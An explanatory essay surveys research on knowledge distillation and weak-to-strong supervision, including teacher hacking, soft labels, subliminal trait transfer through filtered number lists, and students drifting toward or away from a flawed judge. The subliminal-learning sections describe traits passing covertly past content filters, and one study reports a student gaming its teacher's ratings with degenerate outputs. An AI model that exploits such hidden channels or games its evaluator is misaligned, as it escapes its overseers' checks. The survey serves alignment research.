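This doesn't explain why a student's departures from an identical teacher should be improvements. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, compared the two networks' probabilities on each example, where earlier work had averaged over all of them. In more than 20 combinations of model and dataset, they found that students tend to exaggerate their teachers' confidence. When an image teacher was unsure of its answer, the student was usually even less sure. In most of the language tasks, when the teacher was confident, the student was even more confident. The exceptions were mainly language models whose teacher and student had different designs.

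Their explanation starts from a known habit of gradient descent, which learns the strongest patterns in the data first. In linear regression, if λ now stands for the strength of a pattern, a teacher that trains for time T learns this fraction of it:

1 − e^(−λT).

A student that trains on the teacher's outputs for time t can learn only from what the teacher has picked up, so its fraction is a product:

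(1 − e^(−λT)) × (1 − e^(−λt)).

Suppose the teacher trains long enough to learn 99% of a strong pattern and 39% of one a tenth as strong. A student distilled from it for equally long learns 99% of the teacher's 99%, which is still about 99% of the strong pattern. But it learns only 39% of the teacher's 39% of the weak pattern, or about 15%.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved this effect for linear regression and observed it in small neural networks. To see how it could help accuracy, they mislabelled some of the photographs in CIFAR-100. Scattered wrong labels tend to correspond to weak patterns, so a teacher fits them poorly and has low confidence on those photographs. The student had even lower confidence on them, and was 3% more accurate than its teacher, which had the same architecture.

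This is encouraging if a judge's mistakes are scattered. But the wrong labels in this experiment were in the teacher's training data, and the teacher had already partly filtered them out. A judge who is consistently and confidently wrong about something common would be supplying a strong pattern, which the same filter would preserve. (A later section covers which patterned mistakes students copy.)

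Filtering can also discard useful information. Nagarajan and colleagues trained one teacher until it fitted all of CIFAR-100 and stopped training another when it fitted only half. A student became more accurate when it learned from the first teacher but less accurate when it learned from the second. They suggest that the second teacher had not yet learned some important but weaker patterns, and that its student learned even less of them.

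### Whether agreement predicts accuracy

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether students that copy more closely are better.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. They found little relation between a student's performance and how often its final answer matched its teacher's. On two of the six mathematics tasks, the relation was clearly negative, with rank correlations of −0.63 and −0.37. On the eight commonsense tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was statistically significant.

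They also measured how closely students followed their teachers' reasoning by counting overlapping phrases in the written steps. This overlap didn't predict performance either. On the mathematics tasks, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.01, so a student could reach the right answer without following its teacher's reasoning closely.

Students still needed good information from their teachers, even though the ones that matched their teachers most often didn't reliably perform best. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to a teacher's outputs, one small student's mathematics score fell from about 56% to 6%. Learning from a teacher with no training on the task could reduce a student's performance by up to 40%.

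Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found the opposite when they varied the amount of training data. They trained pairs of students that differed only in whether they learned from a teacher's probabilities or from correct labels. With a tenth of the teacher's CIFAR-100 data, the student with correct labels got 35% of test images right, and the student with a teacher got 61%. With all the data, the scores were 74% and 77%. Across datasets of different sizes, the students that gained most from a teacher were also those whose agreement with it rose most. The researchers concluded that Stanton and colleagues' view needed revising, though agreement never reached 100% in the new experiments either.

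Much of this correlation may simply reflect the student's rising accuracy. A student that goes from 35% to 61% accuracy will almost inevitably agree more often with a teacher that is right about three-quarters of the time, even if it learns none of that teacher's peculiarities. A student of an unrelated teacher would help to separate this effect from copying, but Lanzillotta and colleagues trained only one teacher for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet.

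These results are easier to reconcile than they look. When data is scarce, a student has a lot to learn from an accurate teacher, so agreement and accuracy rise together. Once a student is competent, its remaining disagreements with the teacher can be improvements or new errors, and it is hard to tell which from the level of agreement alone.

Studies from 2026 mostly fit this account. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* tested image classifiers on the ten-category dataset CIFAR-10. Some students gained much more accuracy than others, but all agreed with their teacher about equally often. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* compared several ways of training a language model on its own attempts, with corrections from a teacher. The most successful version solved 53.9% of its training tasks and agreed with the teacher only 57.3% of the time, while the versions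 it was compared against agreed 62.5% to 78.1% of the time. The most successful version also used about three times as much text from the teacher, so the extra help may explain its success better than its independence does.

Lanzillotta and colleagues' most worrying result for a model that learns from a judge came when data was plentiful. They gave some CIFAR-10 students up to 20 times as many images as the teacher had trained on. At that scale, students trained on correct labels overtook those trained on the teacher's outputs, whose accuracy levelled off slightly above the teacher's own. This happened even when the student was the larger network. When the student was about 77 times the size of its teacher, correct labels already worked better with around 70% as much data as the teacher had.

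The researchers warn that they didn't tune the training settings in these experiments. Still, the result makes sense. More labels reduce the random part of a student's error, but not the part that comes from the teacher being wrong. A developer who collects ten times as many answers from the same judge should expect a student that is closer to the judge but may not be much closer to the truth.

### When closer copying leads away from the truth

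In most of these experiments, students that copied their teachers more closely did not become much worse at the actual task. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) explains theoretically how a student's error against an imperfect teacher can keep falling while its error on the actual task does not. A student can also get further from the truth as it gets closer to its teacher.

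In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) built an experiment to detect this effect. They called it *teacher hacking*, by analogy with reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in how it is scored. Nobody knows the true distribution of good responses for ordinary text, so nobody can measure how far a student is from it. The researchers therefore treated one language model, the oracle, as the truth. A teacher learned from the oracle's responses, and a smaller student learned from the teacher.

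They could then use prompts held out from training to track two distances as the student trained. A developer could measure the student's distance from its teacher in practice, but normally can't measure its distance from the oracle. Teacher hacking occurs when the student moves closer to the teacher while moving further from the oracle.

In the main experiment, the student learned to summarise news articles by making 50 passes through a fixed set of responses the teacher had written. At first it moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle. Later it continued to approach the teacher but drifted away from the oracle, so comparing it only with the teacher would have shown steady improvement.

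The drift didn't happen when the teacher wrote new responses for every pass, and the student kept getting closer to both. Having the student write the responses while the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word also prevented it. Replacing just 10% of the fixed data with fresh text from the student stopped the drift from getting worse.

| What the student trained on | Distance from the teacher | Distance from the oracle |
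|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses, 1–3 passes | Falls | Stays stable |
| Fixed responses, up to 50 passes | Keeps falling | Falls, then rises |
| Fixed responses to fewer prompts, with more per prompt | Almost the same as above | Rises more |
| New responses on every pass | Keeps falling | Keeps falling |

The third row shows the effect of prompt variety. Tiapkin and colleagues kept the total number of responses constant but drew them from half or a fifth of the prompts. The student matched its teacher about as well as before but ended up further from the oracle. On translation, using fewer prompts had almost no effect, perhaps because the sentences were already short and similar.

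The drift also appeared in translation and instruction-following, and with other ways of measuring the distances. It wasn't universal, because when a large teacher taught a much smaller student, the student eventually moved away from the teacher as well. This was ordinary overfitting, in which the student memorised its training examples and did worse on new ones.

The researchers found a possible warning sign that doesn't require an oracle. When they plotted the student's distance from the teacher against training time on logarithmic scales, it fell along a straight line with fresh responses, but with fixed responses it bent away from that line when the drift began.

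In these experiments, though, fresh data helped by making the student copy its teacher *more* closely, and the teacher was a better guide to the oracle than the student's own habits were. Even a perfect copy would be as far from the oracle as the teacher was, so fresh data doesn't fix the problem of learning from a bad judge. Tiapkin and colleagues note that teacher hacking would also occur if the student started out closer to the truth than its teacher. This is the situation in the vault, where each fresh answer from the judge would pull the model further from the accurate information it already had.

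Training on fresh text has also failed in practice. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied language models that write their own practice responses, which a teacher model rates by the probabilities it assigns to them. In one setting, the student became 16.2 points more accurate and behaved much like its teacher. In another, the teacher's ratings didn't track the quality of the solutions. The student learned to produce a narrow set of degenerate responses that the teacher rated highly, but it didn't learn to reason as the teacher did.

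### Which way the departures go

It is tempting to read low fidelity as good news, on the grounds that a student that often departs from its judge can't be simulating it. Stanton and colleagues' results on film reviews show why this doesn't follow. The task was to say whether a review was positive or negative. Since there were only two possible answers, their published averages are enough to work out how many mistakes teacher and student shared:

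share both get wrong = (teacher's error + student's error − disagreement) / 2.

The teacher was wrong on 20.6% of reviews, the student was wrong on 19.6%, and they disagreed on 13.5%. Both were therefore wrong on about 13.4%, so the student repeated about 65% of the teacher's mistakes. ImageNet has many possible answers, so the same calculation there gives only a minimum for how often both were wrong.

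| Task | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement | Teacher's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 65% |
| Film reviews | Average of five | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 77% |
| ImageNet | One network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | At least 42% |
| ImageNet | Average of five | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | At least 55% |

Some of these mistakes would have occurred without copying, because networks tend to misclassify the same reviews. The reviews on which student and teacher disagreed are more informative. Out of every 100 reviews, the student with a single teacher corrected about seven of the teacher's mistakes and made about six new ones. The student with the five-network teacher was wrong in more than half of the disagreements. Neither student did much better than chance when it disagreed with its teacher, and nothing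 suggests that either had a better source of knowledge about the reviews.

A student can differ from its judge because training left it a poor match, because it exaggerated the judge's strongest habits, or because it fell into a degenerate pattern. All of these can happen without the student tracking the facts, so low fidelity alone is not evidence that it does. It would be better evidence if the student were usually right when it disagreed with its judge, especially on questions the judge gets wrong for a predictable reason.

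## What soft labels reveal about the teacher

In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, softening the teacher's probabilities helped students copy it more than most changes to the training images did. Softening helps because a classifier's output contains more than its chosen answer. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but still one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The information in these small probabilities is known as *dark knowledge*.

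### Temperature

A classifier first computes a score for each possible answer, called a *logit*, and then turns the logits z into probabilities:

probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the *temperature*, which is normally 1. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces logits of 5, 3 and 0.

| Answer | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
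| Wolf | 3 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Car | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The higher temperature keeps the answers in the same order but gives the unlikely ones much more influence on the student's loss. This matters most when the teacher is nearly certain. It might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. This difference is useful information about the two shapes, but it has almost no effect on training at a temperature of 1. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature for both teacher and student while training the student, then set the student's back to 1.

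At very high temperatures, the student in effect matches the teacher's logits directly, and the logit for "car" matters as much as the one for "dog". This can be a disadvantage because the teacher's training barely constrains its most negative logits, which may be mostly noise. When Hinton and colleagues shrank a student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones.

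### Facts about the world and facts about the teacher

A student can learn a lot about the world from the small probabilities in soft labels. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits in the ordinary way, and it made 146 errors on the test set. When they also trained it to match a larger network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. The larger network had trained on digits shifted by a pixel or two, and the small network benefited from this without seeing any shifted digits.

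They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when labelling other digits. In speech recognition, a network trained on 3% of the data reached 57.0% accuracy with soft labels and 44.5% with hard ones. Training on all the data with hard labels gave 58.9%.

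But the same numbers also reflect the teacher's flaws, and can pass them on to the student even if the teacher labels every training example correctly. Suppose the teacher associates snow with wolves. It still labels a dog in the snow "dog", but it gives "wolf" a higher probability than it would on grass. A student trained only on the hard label "dog" learns nothing about this association, but one trained on soft labels learns to raise the probability of "wolf" whenever there is snow, and may then call some other snowy dog a wolf.

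### A judge who hesitates

Human judges also provide soft labels, such as vote shares, confidence ratings or marks out of ten. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) suggests that when a classifier gives several answers a high probability, the example probably lies near the boundary between them. A split vote or a middling score similarly hints at where a judge draws the line.

Suppose 100 engineers vote on whether each snippet of code works, and 30 of them hold the wrong belief from the earlier example about dividing negative numbers. The majority is right every time, so a student trained only on the majority's answer has no mistake to copy. A student trained on the votes gets 30 wrong ones on each snippet where the belief matters and perhaps two on other snippets. If 70 engineers held the wrong belief, the majority label would be wrong on those snippets, but the 30 dissenting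 votes would show that it was doubtful.

The votes also make the pattern much cheaper to learn. In the first case, the vote of one randomly chosen engineer on an affected snippet supplies, on average,

0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.02) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.98) ≈ 0.83 bits

of evidence that these snippets are different. By the earlier bit count, a 100-bit rule describing the pattern would pay for itself after about 120 affected snippets. If all 100 votes count as separate evidence, two snippets are enough.

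So a student could use the judge's hesitation to discount doubtful labels, or to learn how the judge errs. Ordinary training rewards only learning the judge's errors, because the loss is lowest when the student reproduces the vote shares, including 70% for the wrong answer where 70 engineers are wrong. The split vote weakens the pull towards the mistake but doesn't reverse it. If the student currently gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.1, a hard label pulls that answer's logit up with a strength of 0.9, and the vote share does so with a strength of 0.6. Getting the student to discount doubtful labels takes a change to the training method, such as weighting labels by confidence.

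Discounting also depends on the judge being unsure about the cases it gets wrong. Everyone who watches the hacked footage from the vault will confidently say that the diamond is safe, so their labels contain no doubt that the student could use.

### Recovering labels the student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová showed how much soft labels can reveal about a particular teacher in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025). They had a teacher memorise a set of labelled examples, gave a student the teacher's soft labels for some of them, and tested the student on the rest. In their cleanest experiments the labels were random, so there was no general rule to discover, and a student could beat chance only by learning something about the teacher.

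In one experiment, the teacher was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each paired at random with one of 1,000 classes. The students were also GPT-2 models and learned from soft labels at a temperature of 20.

| Share of the teacher's examples the student saw | Accuracy on the examples it didn't see |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
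| 80% | 65.2% |
| Random guessing | 0.1% |

A simpler model shows how this is possible. In logistic regression with 1,600 inputs, the teacher has 1,600 weights. Each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it gives the student one linear equation in the teacher's weights, and about 1,600 of these equations are enough to solve for all the weights. A teacher of this size can memorise roughly 3,100 random yes-or-no labels. A student that recovers the weights can reproduce all of these labels, including those for examples it was never trained on. A hard label gives only the sign of the weighted sum, so it constrains the weights far less.

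When Behrens and Zdeborová set the smallest probabilities in each soft label to zero, students learning from a small neural network recovered fewer of the hidden labels.

Another experiment is closer to the problem of a mistaken judge. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The teacher was trained on 30% of all possible sums, and the researchers stopped its training after it had memorised these but before it had learned to add. At a temperature of 10, students could recover the memorised answers they hadn't seen, in some cases all of them, but they did no better than the teacher on new sums, even after training five times as long. At a temperature of 0.1, where the labels were almost hard, students given enough examples went on to learn addition, which their teacher hadn't learned.

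Here the more informative labels kept students from surpassing their teacher. But the low-temperature students had an advantage that a judge's student may lack, because the answers their teacher had memorised were all correct. Hardening a judge's labels would hide the judge's uncertainty without correcting the judge's mistakes.

### Traits carried by lists of numbers

Hard labels can also leak information about a teacher. Each one is a sample from the teacher's probabilities, so a large collection of them approximates the teacher's soft labels. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a student trained on a teacher's samples can pick up the teacher's traits even when they have no visible connection to the data.

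Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a language model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard replies that are badly formatted or contain anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000. They then train a student on these lists, starting from the same model without the instruction. After training, the student names cats as its favourite animal more often than before, sometimes with enthusiasm ("Purrfect! Cats, of course!").

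The filter can't remove the trait because no single reply contains it. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to pick. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that traced most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Leaving those positions out of training mostly stopped the trait from transferring.

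Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The effect didn't appear when teacher and student came from different starting models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias such as "AI is superior to humans". In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes picked up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait.

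### One small step from the same starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the shared start matters. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a version for a student that minimises its squared error against the teacher's outputs. Let d be the teacher's weights minus the starting weights it shares with the student. Let J be the table of how much each output on the student's training inputs changes when each weight changes. For a small step of size η,

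student's first step ≈ η JᵀJd,

d · (student's first step) ≈ η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

Jd is roughly the change that the teacher's training made to its outputs on those inputs. Its squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step can't go against the direction in which the teacher moved. If the teacher moved by one small step that lowered its own loss, the student's step will also lower that loss or leave it unchanged. Both results hold for any student inputs, even ones unrelated to the teacher's task.

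If the student and teacher started from different weights, the student's errors would mostly reflect that difference, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The theorem covers only one step and doesn't establish how large the effect is.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the effect persists under ordinary training. The teacher was a small digit classifier with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning, and it was trained only on its ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights, saw only images of noise, and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

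On 78% of its training steps, the student moved at least slightly in a direction that also improved digit recognition. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. But when the researchers removed that component from each step, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still matched the spare outputs about equally well. Learning the digits was therefore an unnecessary by-product of matching its training data.

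### How much depends on the shared start

Follow-up studies differ on how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size. It also depended on the surrounding text. A student whose training prompts all began with Qwen's standard instructions named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test prompts began with the same instructions, and in 12.9% when they didn't. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

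Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, that the effect is typically absent when all the weights can change, but that explicit penalties on how far the student moved could bring it back. This weakens the hope that a regulariser will make a student ignore its judge's quirks. A student that can make only limited changes may match the teacher's numbers most easily by adopting the trait that produced them.

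In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer while training all the weights of a small model. They also tested pairs of models that had less and less in common. For each kind of pair, they counted how often a student of a biased teacher favoured the animal more than every control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
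|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

So the teacher and student don't strictly need a shared start, but number lists transmit much less of the trait without it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait shifts a model's number choices in an essentially arbitrary way, which only a model with the same internal structure can reverse. That would explain the large advantage of identical pairs, but not the smaller effects between unrelated ones. Part of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, one family of models kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, and another kept 5% to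 36%.

With soft labels, pairs of identical models lost most of their advantage. The student wrote ordinary text with no animals in it, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The likely reason is dark knowledge, since the labels included the teacher's probabilities for "bear" even though the word wasn't in the text. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer between identical models but didn't stop it. It almost eliminated transfer between two models of different sizes, in the only direction reported.

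### Why a shared start made no difference in 2021

Stanton and colleagues found that their image classifiers copied the teacher no better when training started from the teacher's initial weights. This seems to contradict the later findings, but the settings differ in several ways.

In the 2021 work, the teacher had trained to completion and ended up far from its starting weights, so an argument about small steps barely applies. In the number-list experiment, the teacher is the student's starting model with an extra instruction, so its weights haven't changed. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, but work cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* found that such an instruction acts much like a fixed shift in the model's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce. The closer parallel in the 2021 work is the student that started partway towards its teacher's *final*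 weights, and that student copied its teacher almost perfectly.

The studies also measured different things. Stanton and colleagues counted matching answers across 100 categories of photograph, and a slight tilt towards one trait wouldn't show up in that count. Their students could also learn the task directly from the teacher's answers to photographs. Kitkana and Arora's student started from random weights too, but its teacher had made only five passes through the data, and the student could learn about digits only from the spare outputs, so a weak effect of the shared start was easy to see.

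### Human judges

A human judge shares no starting weights with the model, so the theorem gives no reason to expect subliminal learning from human labels. Experiments with AI judges suggest that sharing starting weights matters.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote number lists, and another copy of the same model, instructed to love a particular animal, judged which lists were better. The student received only the judge's rankings, yet for two of the three animals its preference moved clearly towards the judge's. The judge ranked the lists by comparing the exact probabilities the model gave each one with and without the instruction. When the researchers instead asked the instructed model which list it preferred, the labels didn't reliably move the student in the expected direction.

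In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a judge with a favourite animal score a student's lists of numbers or invented syllables, and trained the student to earn higher scores. When the judge was built on the student's own starting model, they detected transfer of the preference in 17 of 48 settings, though the shifts were small and seldom changed the animal the student named. When the judge came from a different model family, they detected none. That judge's favourite animal still affected its scores, but it gave high scores to different lists, and rewarding those didn't push the student towards the animal.

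A person presumably resembles the student even less than another language model does. But people often give feedback in writing, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. A model trained on human writing may also be able to infer a labeller's views from the labels, as a reader could, and this wouldn't require shared weights.

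The same is true of what soft labels reveal, since the logistic-regression student could solve for its teacher's weights from any starting point, or without one. But human labels are much coarser. Behrens and Zdeborová's GPT-2 teacher gave 1,000 precise probabilities per example, while the votes of ten people can split in only 11 ways, which is at most 3.5 bits. That is far too little to reconstruct a person, but over thousands of labels it is enough to learn that engineers tend to disagree about negative division.

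## Strong models trained by weaker supervisors

In the vault problem, a student model has information its judge lacks. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large test of that situation. They had no model more capable than its human overseers, so they used a small language model as the judge.

### The three models behind each result

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had so far learned only to predict text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

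For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of the training examples, then had it label the other half. It hadn't trained on those examples, so its labels contained the kind of mistakes it would make on any new question. They then fine-tuned a large model on these labels in the ordinary way. To find the strong ceiling, which counts as a PGR of 100%, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels.

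The tasks included 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model reads the moves of a game so far and must find the best next move. The last task was *reward modelling*, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions as scores for training chatbots. For this task, the researchers used data from ChatGPT's development.

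| Task | Supervisor's labels | Passes through the data | PGR after plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Soft | 2 | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Hard | 5 | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Soft | 1 | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Little change |

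Almost every student did better than its supervisor, even though copying the supervisor exactly would have given the lowest loss. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots on human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people without improvements.

A positive PGR can also hide damage. On chess, some students of very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning. The models' pretraining data included many games by good players, so they could already solve some puzzles, and training on bad labels made them worse. Such a student still has a positive PGR if it beats its supervisor.

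### Signs of imitation

Students agreed with their supervisors very often, and in many cases noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with its supervisor only where the supervisor was right too. Any agreement beyond that has to come from shared mistakes, so

share of mistakes repeated ≥ (agreement − supervisor's accuracy) / (1 − supervisor's accuracy).

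If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 82% of the time, the student repeats at least 40% of the supervisor's mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, agreement is higher than the student's own accuracy exactly when the student repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues reported agreement below the student's accuracy in a handful of settings, all with a modified loss that a later section describes.

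Some of these shared mistakes would have occurred without copying, so changes in a student's accuracy during training are better evidence of imitation. Accuracy usually rose throughout training when student and supervisor were close in size, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then fell well before the student had finished one pass through the data (an *epoch*).

The most likely explanation is that these students had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. This wasn't ordinary overfitting, because they hadn't yet seen any example twice.

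To estimate how much performance the students lost by training too long, the researchers stopped training at the point where each student did best on the correct labels. This added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling, compared with training to the end. Choosing the best point on a noisy curve slightly exaggerates these gains. A real overseer also couldn't use this method, because it requires the correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the *supervisor's* labels on held-out questions recovered only about 5 of those 15 points.

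### Why larger students repeated fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated a smaller share of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though larger students have more capacity to learn a supervisor's habits. On the language tasks, the same trend appeared when the researchers compared the students' probabilities instead of their chosen answers.

This seems at odds with the accuracy curves, which fell mainly when the gap was large. I think both results depend on how well each student could do the task at the start. A small student is hardly better than its supervisor, so it would make many of the same mistakes anyway and has little accuracy to lose by copying. A large student can already answer more questions correctly after pretraining, so it can lose much of that advantage and still repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than the small one.

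For the same reason, the trend overstates how strongly large students resist copying. Suppose a supervisor gets 30 questions wrong. A small student that would have missed 20 of them on its own will share those 20 mistakes even if it learns nothing about the supervisor, while a large student might have missed only five. The strong ceiling is a fairer baseline because it wasn't trained on the supervisor's labels. The mistakes to attribute to training are those the student shares with its supervisor but the ceiling does not.

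Even so, a large student that copied its supervisor perfectly would repeat every mistake, and these students didn't. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited fine-tuning data. They connect this with Stanton and colleagues' finding that students often fail to match their teachers even when they have the capacity.

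### Why people may be easier to copy than small networks

Burns and colleagues warned that their setup may make imitation look like less of a problem than it will be. Their students had never learned to predict what small models would say, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

A model that has read years of programmers' questions and bug reports may already have seen the engineer's misconception about how a programming language rounds negative numbers, and a few labels could be enough to make the model reproduce it. It would have read much less about which questions a particular small network gets wrong. A larger student could therefore be worse at copying a small network's mistakes but better at copying a person's.

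The reward modelling result gives a small reason for doubt. The "correct" labels there were people's choices, so a student that already had a good understanding of human raters should have been able to predict what people preferred despite the supervisor's mistakes. Yet students recovered only about 10% of the gap. Predicting those raters was evidently hard for text-prediction models in 2023. Current models have had far more exposure to human feedback, so I wouldn't put much weight on this.

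The researchers' other caveat is that the students' pretraining data contains plenty of human-level answers, probably including some to questions very like those in the tests. The supervisor's labels may only have needed to point the student towards something people had already written down. Knowledge that a model works out for itself, such as how a new kind of theft would succeed, may be harder to draw out.

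One experiment avoids part of this problem by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for much stronger networks that had learned from images without any category labels. After training on AlexNet's labels, these networks were still much more accurate than AlexNet, so weak labels can bring out an ability that a model has never seen anyone demonstrate.

### What the student brings from pretraining

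The research group EleutherAI repeated the language tests with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student did better than its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The main runs used an extra loss term, which made little difference at that scale. These models are small by current standards, and the other follow-ups described here mostly use students with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

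EleutherAI's explanation fits the earlier bit count. The labels favour the supervisor's habits over the truth, but pretraining gives the student a strong initial bias towards the truth. Enough labels would eventually outweigh that bias.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested where this leaning comes from. They took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining, and trained each as a student of a smaller model to predict which replies people consider more helpful or less harmful. Students trained from the earliest snapshots failed to beat their supervisors. Students from later snapshots did beat them, until accuracy levelled off and fluctuated across the snapshots that followed.

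A student's success correlated closely with how well a simple linear classifier could predict the correct answer from the snapshot's internal activity. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the classifier's performance explained about 90% of the variation in student success. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove a related result for two-layer networks, showing that a weak model's labels draw out features that the strong model learned in pretraining.

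This supports the view that weak labels mostly bring out what the student already has. But Yao and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a frozen network, for one epoch, which made the student less able to learn its supervisor's habits than full fine-tuning would have. They also used small models as supervisors. If the supervisor were human, more pretraining would help the student predict the supervisor's judgments as well as the correct answers.

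### Mistakes a student cannot reproduce

A student can also beat its supervisor because some of the supervisor's mistakes are out of its reach. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that fit a linear layer to a fixed set of features. When they measure error as the average squared distance from the truth, it splits exactly:

supervisor's error = part the student can reproduce + part it can't

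student's error = error it would have with correct labels + part it can reproduce

The student outperforms its supervisor if the part of the supervisor's error it can't reproduce is larger than the error it would have had anyway. In one example, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. The only difference is whether the student can reproduce the large part of the supervisors' error.

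So the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from, because small mistakes that the student can copy may do more harm than large ones that it can't.

Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can reveal which case applies. They describe two possible truths under which the supervisors give the same answers and the students learn the same things. Training on a certain supervisor's labels adds 1 to the squared error under one truth and removes 3 under the other. Telling the two apart requires some correct labels. The vault's developers have much the same problem when they try to work out from a reporter's answers which kind of reporter they have.

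Large networks don't have such a fixed boundary when training adjusts all their weights. In practice, what they can reproduce depends on the length of training and the number of labels.

### Longer training

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained larger GPT-2 and Pythia models for too long on labels from the smallest model in each family. The task was to pick the less harmful of two replies. As the number of epochs increased, the larger models' accuracy fell towards their supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 model eventually dropped below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%.

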